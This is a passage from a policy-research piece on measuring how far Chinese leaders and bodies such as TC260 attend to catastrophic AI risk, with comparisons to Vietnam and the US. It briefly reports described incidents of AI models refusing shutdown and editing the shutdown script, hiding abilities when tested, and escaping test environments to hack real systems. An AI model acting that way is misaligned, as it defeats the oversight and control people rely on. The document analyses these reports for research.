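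The expert normally explains the subject and makes recommendations, and the members hold a discussion before Xi speaks. Some sessions have no lecturer. According to the list on 人民网, the members prepared on their own for the sessions of January 2023 and January 2024 and then presented their thoughts to each other.

The calendar seems to limit Xi's choice of topics. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the late-June session dealt with Party theory or discipline, just before the Party's anniversary on July 1. In 2023, 2024 and 2026, the late-July session was about the military, just before Army Day on August 1. Because a year can have as few as five sessions, this pattern leaves little room for AI, and researchers can infer less from a year without an AI session than it first appears.

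The Party doesn't explain how it picks lecturers. Most on the list are university professors or researchers at ministry or Party institutes, while officers or military researchers usually lecture on defense. A lecturer's specialty is still a clue to what the leaders wanted to hear about. In April 2025 they chose Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), a newsletter from the AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes him as an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition who has rarely discussed large models in public. He had also been a delegate to three Party congresses, so the leadership may have valued his political standing as much as his field.

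The public sees only Xinhua's summary, usually published the next day. It names the lecturer, notes that the Politburo listened and held a discussion, and devotes the rest to what Xi said. Nobody outside the room knows what Zheng recommended or what the members asked him. The Party treats discussion among its leaders as internal, and a summary lets it give officials one clear message without revealing doubts or disagreements.

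These summaries reach low-level Party organizations. In December 2025, a Party committee at the Beijing Institute of Technology included one in its monthly study packet (前沿交叉科学院党委, *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编*, 2025). The summary takes up about two pages, while the Party's proposals for the Five-Year Plan take up 34. Researchers who compare these texts by length need to allow for such differences in format.

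### Two sessions on AI, six and a half years apart

The Politburo held its first session on AI on October 31, 2018, and its second on April 25, 2025. In both, Xi called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable." The first session covered the state of the technology and its trends, and the second covered developing and regulating it.

Georgetown's CSET translated Xinhua's summary of the 2025 session. Only one of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech is about risk. In it, Xi warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges", calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and demands faster work on laws and ethical rules.

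DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy, published a *Forum* on the session in which specialists read the same page of text differently. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the text differed from earlier Party statements, despite the changes in the technology. She noted that the summary doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence, and saw the choice of Zheng as a further sign that these didn't especially interest the Politburo.

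Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented," and that a document of this rank usually gives safety only a sentence or two. But they concluded that Xi had emphasized existing policy more strongly but had not changed its direction. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the most advanced risks.

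Other contributors thought the speech was mainly about something else. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society focused on Xi's call for China to master advanced chips and software, which he read as a response to American export controls. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw a plan to compete with the United States by using AI across the economy, with less interest in racing to AGI.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Toner was looking for named technologies and dangers, which the summary lacks, while Singer was looking for a change in tone and specific measures, which it has. The main question is how much a few new words mean in a text that Party staff write so carefully. The government later repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which favors taking the new words seriously but doesn't show which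 emergencies the leaders had in mind.

Some of Singer's other inferences are weaker. Xi called AI a "global public good", and Singer took this as a sign that ideas from international AI safety meetings had reached Beijing. Scientists at one of those meetings did use the phrase in a 2024 statement, but Chinese diplomats had long used similar language about trade and infrastructure.

### Sessions on other subjects

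By the end of July 2026, the current Politburo had held 27 study sessions. The list on 人民网 and Xinhua's summaries give the subjects of 25 of them, and of those only the April 2025 session was about AI. Three later sessions covered topics close enough to AI that researchers should check the texts.

| Session | Subject | What the published account contains on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2025 | Governing the internet | Concern about controlling online discussion, with no sign of catastrophic risk |
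| January 30, 2026 | Future industries | A call to "guard against related risks," without naming AI |
| July 30, 2026 | Modernizing the military | A call for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, with nothing on its dangers |

The November session shows that Party leaders can worry about controlling the internet without worrying about losing control of AI. The introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that Xi appeared to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. In July 2026, Xi told the Politburo to build up an "intelligentized" military system, according to Xinhua. A keyword search would find that passage, but it counts only as attention to AI in general. CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) shows that the April 2026 session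 on emergencies dealt with natural disasters.

The January session is harder to code. Xi wanted regulation that kept new industries well managed but free to grow. In CSIS's full translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), his only reference to danger is the vague phrase in the table. Yet Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies later wrote that Xi had warned about loss of control at this session, while discussing future technologies in general. She may have used a fuller version of the speech released afterward. If so, a team that coded only Xinhua's summary would record no specific risk, while a team with the longer text could code the speech as "possibly catastrophic."

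It's also unclear whether the public list of subjects is complete. In September 2026 China National Radio named quantum technology among the subjects of the current Politburo's sessions, but none of the 25 titles mentions it. It could have been the subject of the 26th session, which is missing from both sources, or of one held after July. Or the broadcaster could have meant part of the session on future industries.

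### The Politburo in 2023 and the plenum in 2024

The Politburo first mentioned artificial general intelligence in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and called for attention to developing the technology and preventing risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* attributes the statement to a study session, but it came from a regular Politburo meeting on the economy. The list of study sessions on 人民网 shows none that April and none on AI that year. A search limited to study sessions would therefore miss the statement.

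The Politburo's mention was brief and came in a summary mostly about the economy. The Chinese term is ambiguous, and the Politburo didn't specify any risks. The mention is good evidence that the leaders had noticed the new models, but weak evidence that they were thinking about catastrophe.

The July 2024 plenum's call for AI safety oversight carries more weight than Xi's remarks nine months later because the whole Central Committee adopted it. But it was one of more than 300 reform measures and was much less specific than his remarks. A higher-ranking document can be less detailed, so researchers should record both rank and detail.

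### Thirty mentions in the Five-Year Plan, or more than fifty?

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government promises to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response." It also plans to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments. The only concrete risks named in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The previous plan had little more on the subject than a brief reference to speeding up innovation in AI safety technology.

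The government also mentions AI's effects on employment several times and promises to monitor the labor market and retrain workers. None of the harms named in the plan counts as catastrophic, but the promise of emergency response could cover much worse harms, so that promise belongs in the "possibly catastrophic" category.

The number of times AI is mentioned is hard to settle. Concordia AI examined 30 mentions, while press reports gave more than 50. The press reports didn't list the passages they counted, so nobody can check exactly why the figures differ, but language probably explains much of the gap. The standard Chinese word for AI, 人工智能, doesn't appear in the terms for embodied AI (具身智能) and AI agents (智能体), though English translators often use "AI" for both. A search for "AI" in an English translation would therefore find more mentions than a search for 人工智能 in the Chinese text.

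The unit of counting could also differ. If a sentence contains the word twice, one person may count one passage and another may count two mentions. Some journalists may also have searched the draft that delegates received at the start of the NPC session, while Concordia AI may have searched the final text.

The counting method matters even to someone interested only in risk. If five mentions concerned risk, they would make up about 17 percent of 30 mentions but only 10 percent of 50, so a broader search alone could make China appear to have become less concerned. Anyone publishing such a count should state the edition, the language, the search terms and whether the unit is a word or a passage.

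The premier presented the Government Work Report at the same NPC session. The 2024 report only briefly mentioned AI innovation and the "AI+" program to spread AI through the economy. The 2025 report added large models, AI-enabled phones and computers, and embodied AI. In 2026 the premier also called for wider use of AI agents, promised support for open-source models, and spoke for the first time of "improving AI governance." Even that phrase counts at most as attention to AI risk in general, since governance can cover anything from copyright to weapons.

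### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On July 17, 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that it was the first time he had attended in person. Premier Li Qiang had opened the two previous conferences, so the change of speaker was itself a signal.

The speech was also unusually open. Arcesati notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that Xi's most detailed remarks on AI had previously come from study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. She says the speech contains his first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which she thinks could indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves.

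Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, observed that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or cover it in a brief catch-all phrase, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Xi had also discussed it at more length than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Chinese leaders took the risks of the underlying models less seriously when China's models lagged behind American ones.

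There are reasons for caution. Heads of state and government were among the guests, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Xi had a diplomatic interest in sounding responsible. Lu leaves open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati doubts that Xi was clearly referring to alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. To her, an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggests that the Party has a broader idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's own judgment and power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, pointed out that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, though releasing powerful models openly increases some of the risks.

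Even so, this is the strongest signal from China's top leadership. A coder could reasonably count "loss of control" as attention to catastrophic risk, while one who requires the speaker to describe a lasting loss would code it as "possibly catastrophic." Both would code the direction as "affirms." Researchers need to include Xi's major speeches at public events, because they would miss this signal if they used only Party decisions and study sessions.

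### What outsiders don't see

Much of what China's leaders write and say about AI never reaches the public. They write instructions on reports that officials send them, circulate internal documents, and give speeches that the Party keeps private.

Even the regular records have gaps. The list on 人民网 goes from the 12th study session, on February 29, 2024, to the 14th, on May 27. The numbering implies a 13th session, but the list gives no date, subject or lecturer for it. CSIS's collection similarly goes from the 25th session to the 27th. Neither gap should count as a session without AI, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the Party kept a meeting secret.

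Published summaries can also be extremely short. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review disciplinary inspection report* (2026) covers a Politburo meeting in two sentences, and the second says only that Xi chaired it. CCTV's Chinese account adds that the Politburo demanded serious efforts to fix the problems inspectors had found. Researchers should use the Chinese versions wherever they can, because an English summary may leave out what they are looking for.

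Other texts come out late. Xi gave his speech on Five-Year Plans on January 20, 2026, and East China Normal University's mathematics school was circulating the full text to its Party members in early May. In December 2026, a Party institute released the second volume of its selected documents from the period since the 2022 congress, according to 人民网. Such volumes fill only some of the gaps because editors choose what goes into them. Researchers should date each speech to the day Xi gave it and treat counts for the most recent year as provisional.

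All this makes silence weak evidence of inattention. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China's leaders discussed loss of control in a given year, and that if they did, there is only a 20 percent chance that any sign of it became public. After a year of public silence, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

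For a legislature that publishes 90 percent of such discussions, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 9 percent.

Silence in the documents still lowers the estimate of officials' concern a little, so it isn't a sign of secret concern. The chance that officials put their concern in published documents can also change. After Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in July 2026, officials could repeat the phrase with less political risk. If it appears more often in Chinese documents in 2027, part of the increase may come from people writing down what they had already been saying in private.

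## Reading Chinese regulators, standards bodies and delegates

China's leaders seldom describe an AI catastrophe in public, but officials and experts below them do so more often. The clearest descriptions come from a standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). It has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and all three versions discuss people losing control of AI. None is binding, and TC260 has little authority of its own, so researchers have to decide how much weight to give its explicit warnings.

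Chinese leaders sometimes speak plainly about AI risk. A month before Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity risked "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary, so a coder should find the premier's own words before counting the statement.

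### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 9, 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), from a European standards project in China, reproduces the committee's English text. TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. Both warnings appeared in a long list of risks that included bias, privacy and misinformation.

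Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025, with more detail on both dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call its passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents, and advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. To prevent loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the committee also added a principle on preventing loss of control.

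A keyword search for "loss of control" could lead researchers to confuse two risks in this document. The weapons passage refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that people lose control of weapons knowledge, while elsewhere the phrase means that people lose control of AI. Both count as catastrophic risk, but researchers who report them separately would have to read each passage to classify it.

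TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on September 14, 2026, describes loss of control partly as something that has begun to happen. One box describes reports of models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. The preface says that AI has started to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it.

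The opening principles call for research toward common rules on AI's "catastrophic risks" and for prompt action on risks to human survival. That is about as explicit as official language gets in any of the four systems. But the paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks also calls innovation and development the first priority.

Some of TC260's wording comes from senior leaders. Its principle on loss of control calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Xi did in his April 2025 speech to the Politburo. Researchers should treat that wording as officials carrying out an instruction, and credit TC260 with what it added, such as the passage on self-improving AI. They should count only the new wording in each version, as with drafts of an EU law.

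### Who wrote the framework, and why it isn't binding

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer consider the strongest of the Chinese agencies that oversee online services, data and AI. For version 2.0, the committee worked with the national computer emergency response center, and the acknowledgments name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, it brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology center, among others, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The text therefore shows what a fairly wide group of experts was willing to publicly endorse with the regulator's approval.

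The framework isn't binding because it is not a law, a regulation or a mandatory technical standard. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, nevertheless calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

Anyone using a database of AI policies could easily miss this. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in CSET's AGORA archive, marks version 1.0 as "enacted," so a count of enacted documents would include it alongside acts of Congress.

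The best argument for taking the framework seriously is TC260's follow-up work. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. So far, though, the finished standards they mention cover the labeling of AI-generated content. TC260 also issued guidelines on AI emergency response in September 2025, but these don't explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

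Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same annual event. It publishes an official English translation of each version, which suggests that it also has foreign readers in mind.

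On September 15, within a day of version 3.0's release, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China took all AI risks very seriously and cited the new framework, according to 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). He called for measures against loss of control and misuse but did not mention biology. As with questions to British ministers, the reporter's concern should not be counted as the government's.

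### The regulator's warning of September 2026

On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (光明网, 2026) reproduces the list. Under the second, Wang said that "extreme" loss-of-control risks had emerged and needed high vigilance. As evidence, Wang cited a series of incidents at large technology companies in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems.

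Biology appeared under the fourth heading, between harmful online content and unemployment. Wang said AI was making it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead people to cross ethical lines in research, but did not mention weapons or epidemics. A headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, nevertheless summed up the warning as "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks." English-speaking readers who know the debate about engineered pandemics would probably read that as something more specific than what Wang said.

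The fifth heading was the "technological hegemony" of certain countries, which Wang accused of using export controls to obstruct others and of producing false test reports to smear foreign models. Because it includes this complaint, the list reads more like a survey of everything the CAC worries about than a warning only about runaway AI. Loss of control is one item on it that has recently moved up.

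### Signs of lower priority

Other experts close to the government don't consider loss of control urgent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, this is because CAICT considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

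This ranking is some of the most useful evidence in the Chinese record because it shows how one influential institution compared the risk with others. A list like TC260's can include nearly thirty risks without anyone having to rank them. A severe danger can still rank low if people think it is years away, so the low ranking isn't a dismissal. CAICT ranked the risks before the incidents that Wang described in September 2026, and it may have changed its view since.

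The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026) also treats safety largely as a condition for growth. It says AI will develop well and sustainably only if the industry builds a "safety core" into the "flywheel" of development. This argument may persuade companies to take safety seriously, but it isn't about catastrophe.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes an official and a researcher from two of the bodies that helped write version 3.0. Neither quoted its passages on catastrophic risk. The official, from the CAC's data and technology center, named two gaps that needed work: regular testing for problems such as contaminated training data and hidden backdoors, and coordination with the rules on data security and personal information. The researcher, from the Academy of Cyberspace Studies, talked about how companies, outside testers and regulators would share the work of assessment.

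China's binding AI rules have mostly dealt with issues other than catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer write that the rules' main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content. More recently, the government adopted rules on AI companions that ban virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Concordia AI concludes that the article created no new binding obligations for developers and serves mainly as a policy signal. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* also says that it sets no detailed duties, but notes that it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

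The table codes these official texts with the categories used for the other systems.

| Text | Who issued it | Harm described | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Standards committee | AI escaping human control, "catastrophic risks" | Catastrophic risk |
| Wang's remarks on AI agents, September 2026 | Deputy head of a CAC bureau | "Extreme" loss of control, illustrated by hacking | AI risk, possibly catastrophic |
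| Wang's remarks on biology, September 2026 | Deputy head of a CAC bureau | Easier access to sensitive fields, breaches of research ethics | AI risk, possibly catastrophic |
| Guo's reply, September 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Loss of control and misuse, not specified | AI risk, possibly catastrophic |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2025 | NPC Standing Committee | Not specified | AI risk |

TC260's framework is the most explicit of these texts but has no legal force, and the text with the most legal force is the vaguest. If researchers weighted every text equally, TC260's output would dominate the Chinese score and make the government look more committed than its laws suggest. Leaving out everything below the leadership, however, would discard the best evidence of which dangers Chinese officials have in mind. A reasonable compromise is to use leadership documents as the main Chinese record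 and the framework as supporting evidence.

### Delegates' proposals at the Two Sessions

Each March the full NPC meets at about the same time as the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members include scholars, executives and athletes. People call the pair of meetings the Two Sessions. Every year NPC deputies submit suggestions and members of the advisory body submit proposals, thousands in all, on everything from school meals to space law. Journalists report the ones they find interesting.

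In March 2025, Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and a deputy to the National People's Congress, called for stricter rules on AI imitations of people's faces and voices. Internet users had made fake recordings of his voice a few months earlier.

Nobody votes on such a suggestion, although English-language news reports sometimes call it a bill. Officials pass it to the relevant ministry, which must reply, usually within a few months, but can decline it. To submit a formal bill, a deputy needs 29 colleagues or a whole delegation to join, and the legislature's committees nearly always study these bills instead of putting them to a vote.

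Suppose a computer scientist in the advisory body proposes a national system for shutting down AI that escapes human control. The proposal counts as attention to catastrophic risk, but it shows only what one expert thinks the government should do. Its closest counterparts elsewhere are a witness's evidence to a select committee and a peer's written question. The proposal is much weaker evidence of official priorities than a bill that a British minister introduces.

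The ministry's reply is stronger evidence than the proposal. If officials answer that they are already working on such a system, that is a government statement and belongs in the record under the ministry's name. But ministries publish only some of their replies, and many delegates give their proposals to the press themselves, so a yearly count of news reports would depend a lot on which delegates wanted publicity. Delegates who are executives also have businesses to promote, and one who sells security software has an obvious reason to warn about insecure AI.

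### A slow legislature is not an empty one

The NPC's work on AI may be informative even though the Party makes the main decisions. In *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020), Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, found that about 48 percent of the laws in the legislature's plans were not passed within the period set for them, and about 12 percent took more than ten years to pass. These delays would be hard to explain if the NPC simply approved whatever the leaders sent it.

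Truex traces delays in Chinese lawmaking to disagreement inside the state, where ministries with competing interests can hold up a draft long before any public vote. A surge of public attention can restart progress on a stalled law. China passed its Food Safety Law in February 2009, for example, a few months after contaminated milk powder made hundreds of thousands of children ill.

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and the NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. By Truex's figures, a delay of a few years is quite ordinary, so it doesn't prove that the leaders don't care about AI risk. It could equally mean that the industry ministry and the CAC can't agree on who should be in charge. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle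 Emerging AI Risks* offers another explanation, that the CAC has become more cautious about binding rules and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence.

An entry in a legislative plan shows that an issue is on the legislature's agenda, and its removal would show that the issue had been dropped. But a plan usually gives only a law's title, so researchers can't tell from it whether a future AI law would deal with catastrophic risk or copyright.

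### Advisers and the safety association

A few scholars and former officials appear repeatedly in China's discussion of extreme AI risks. They help write frameworks, advise ministries, draft model laws and meet foreign experts. Their views can reach the leadership, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular recommendation did. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter listed new "expert draft AI Laws" among its topics. Law professors wrote these drafts, so recording one as a government draft would wrongly attribute it to the National People's Congress.

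The best-known group is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the French AI summit in February 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports, and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The British institute is part of a government department and tests models with its own staff, whereas the Chinese association is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT and Tsinghua University. Its statements therefore represent experts with good official connections rather than the state.

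The China AI Safety and Development Association lists safety before development in its English name, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network." The difference is small, but it is a good reason to code Chinese institutions from their Chinese texts.

In July 2025 the association hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A deputy mayor of the city and the head of a center under the national planning agency spoke, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). CAICT's president led the release there of new industry safety commitments, which added the prevention of frontier AI risks to a version from December 2024. The officials' presence shows that the government approved of the discussion. The commitments themselves hardly count as government attention, since companies sign them voluntarily.

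### Vietnam's legislature passed an AI law

Vietnam is also a one-party state, and the Communist Party of Vietnam's Politburo sets the general direction. In December 2024 the Politburo adopted Resolution 57, which made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority. The National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry, with provisions on AI, in June 2025. That December it passed a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence, a step China has put off. The AI law took effect in March 2026 and regulates AI systems according to their risk.

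A count of dedicated AI laws would therefore give Vietnam one and China none, although TC260 had by then published two frameworks that discuss AI escaping human control. The term "high-risk" in Vietnam's law also doesn't, alone, show attention to catastrophic risk. As with the EU's AI Act, coders would have to read each article to see which harms legislators had in mind.

Vietnam's National Assembly leaves a better public record of its proceedings than the NPC does. It televises deputies' questioning of ministers and publishes transcripts of debates. Edmund Malesky and Paul Schuler used such transcripts in *Nodding or Needling* (2010) to study which deputies spoke up. They found that deputies who were full-time, locally nominated or had faced more competitive elections participated more and were more responsive to their constituents. The assembly can also reject major government plans, as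 it did in 2010 with a high-speed railway expected to cost about $56 billion.

The Party vets the candidates, and nearly all deputies are Party members. Malesky and Schuler found that the regime's nomination and election rules shaped how responsive deputies were. A deputy might freely ask a minister about AI fraud or job losses but still avoid questioning a policy that the Politburo has settled. The transcripts are good evidence of which AI problems reach the assembly, but Politburo resolutions are better evidence of national priorities.

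Knowing that a country has one ruling party isn't enough to decide which records to search. In Vietnam, parliamentary questions and debates would be a sensible place to start, alongside Party resolutions. In China, a search of parliamentary questions and debates would find almost nothing, because the NPC doesn't publish its deputies' discussions in full, and much of the detailed argument about AI risk takes place in standards committees and think tanks.

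## Putting different records on one scale

Congress holds hundreds of hearings a year, while the Politburo held five study sessions in 2025. To put such records on one scale, researchers have to decide which records to pair, what to divide each count by, and how long a period to cover. Any of these decisions can change which government looks more attentive.

### Pairing records that do the same job

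The safest comparisons pair leaders' agendas with leaders' agendas, technical bodies with technical bodies, and legislatures with legislatures. In the table, "weak" means a poor match.

| Function | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set priorities | Presidential orders and White House announcements | Statements by the prime minister and other ministers | European Council conclusions | Plenum decisions and Politburo meeting summaries; study sessions (weak) |
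| Government presents its program for the year | State of the Union address (weak) | King's Speech | Commission work programme | Government Work Report |
| Regulators and technical bodies advise developers | Guidance from the Commerce Department's AI testing center | AI Security Institute research (weak) | Code of practice for general-purpose models | TC260's safety framework |
| Legislators examine an issue | Committee hearings | Select committee inquiries | European Parliament committee hearings | NPC legislative plans (weak) |
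| Individual members raise an issue | Introduced bills | Written questions | Written questions | Deputies' suggestions (weak) |

Study sessions are a weak match because they are lectures, while the other records in that row contain decisions or commitments. The State of the Union address is also a weak match because the president can't make Congress pass what it proposes. The British institute mostly publishes research and test results, whereas TC260 tells developers what to do. The two Chinese entries at the bottom are weak matches because legislative plans list little more than titles and the public sees only some of the suggestions. Vietnam's parliamentary transcripts would fill those rows better.

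Researchers should choose which records to pair before they count anything, because someone who counts first can usually find a pair that favors one country. Even two records of the same body can lead to different results. The list of ordinary Politburo meetings on 人民网 has 14 entries from the end of March 2025 to the end of June 2026, and none has AI as a main subject. Over the same period, one of the six study sessions with known subjects was about AI. AI's share of the Politburo's agenda was therefore 0 or 17 percent, depending on the record. Zero is a slight understatement, since one of the 14 meetings discussed the draft Five-Year Plan, which covers AI.

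### Shares instead of totals

An attention share is the number of items on an issue divided by all the items in the same record over the same period. If ministers make 200 statements in a year and four are about AI, AI's share is 2 percent. Using shares means that a parliament that meets every day doesn't score higher than one that meets every other week just because it produces more items.

The Comparative Agendas Project's codebook has 21 main topics and more than 200 subtopics. Coders assign each hearing, bill or speech to a single subtopic, so the shares of all the topics in a record add up to 100 percent. Because countries share the codebook, a researcher can compare defense's share of hearings in the United States with its share of parliamentary questions in Denmark.

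The codebook has no category for catastrophic AI risk. Coders could put a hearing on AI and biological weapons under defense, health or technology, depending on what the witnesses emphasized. Assigning one topic to each item also hides secondary subjects. *Xi Focus* (2026), Xinhua's English report on the July 2026 study session about the military, mentions "unmanned intelligent technologies" in one of its 13 sentences. Coders would therefore count the session only as defense. Researchers can still use the project's totals as denominators and add their own tag for catastrophic risk.

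The Comparative Agendas Project has not finished its work on China. A 2023 notice on its website, *Policy Punctuations in China*, announces an article by Xiaolei Qin and Jing Huang that describes some of the Chinese team's data. But after June 2025 the website still listed China among nine projects "in development", along with Russia and South Korea. Other researchers have applied the project's codebook themselves. *Policy Punctuations and Issue Diversity on the Chinese Government Agenda, 1949-2022* (Chen and Thomson, 2023) uses it to code all of China's five-year plans and national laws from those years.

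### One study session out of 25

By the end of April 2026, the current Politburo had held 25 study sessions, and 人民网 gives the subjects of 24. One of those 24 was about AI, or 4.2 percent. The military session that July brings the known subjects to 25 and the AI share to 4.0 percent.

The December figure is an estimate. In each of the previous three years, the Politburo held one to three sessions from August to December 5, so by that date in 2026 it had probably held 28 to 30. If the total was 30 and none of the other five sessions was about AI, the share would be 3.3 percent. A second AI session among those five would double it to 6.7 percent.

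A share that depends so heavily on one session needs an interval around it. Suppose every session has the same underlying chance, p, of being about AI. The usual exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, finds the lowest and highest values of p that are reasonably consistent with one AI session out of 25:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.1 percent

(1 − p)²⁵ + 25p(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 20 percent

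The chance of getting one or more AI sessions would be 2.5 percent at the lower value, and the chance of getting one or none would be 2.5 percent at the upper value. For the 24 sessions known in April, the interval is 0.1 to 21 percent.

Xi doesn't choose topics at random, and he seldom repeats one soon afterward. The 4.0 percent share is exact for the 25 known sessions. The interval matters when someone treats the share as a sign of the leadership's general interest in AI, because one different choice by Xi would have cut the share to zero or doubled it. Six of the sessions fell in late June or late July, when the Party usually studies its own affairs or the military. Leaving those out raises AI's share to 5.3 percent.

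The nearest American counterpart is the president's executive orders. The Federal Register lists 225 that Trump signed in 2025, and six have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. Including two others, one on data centers and one on a program to use AI in science, would raise the count to eight. Stanford HAI's count of 28 AI-related regulations from the Executive Office of the President would be the wrong number to divide by 225, because it may include documents other than executive orders.

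Stanford HAI counts AI witnesses at congressional hearings but gives no total to divide by, so the last row of the table uses invented numbers to show the calculation.

| Record | Items on AI | All items | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study sessions with known subjects, October 2022 to July 2026 | 1 | 25 | 4.0% | 0.1% to 20% |
| Politburo study sessions, 2025 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
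| Trump's executive orders, 2025, by title | 6 | 225 | 2.7% | 1.0% to 5.7% |
| Congressional hearings over two years (invented) | 45 | 1,500 | 3.0% | 2.2% to 4.0% |

Both American intervals lie inside both Chinese ones, so China's leaders could be giving AI a much smaller share of their agenda than Trump did in 2025, or a share several times larger. More American data would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty is on the Chinese side. In the invented example, AI would have to be the subject of more than a fifth of all hearings for the American interval to lie entirely above the Chinese one for 2022–26.

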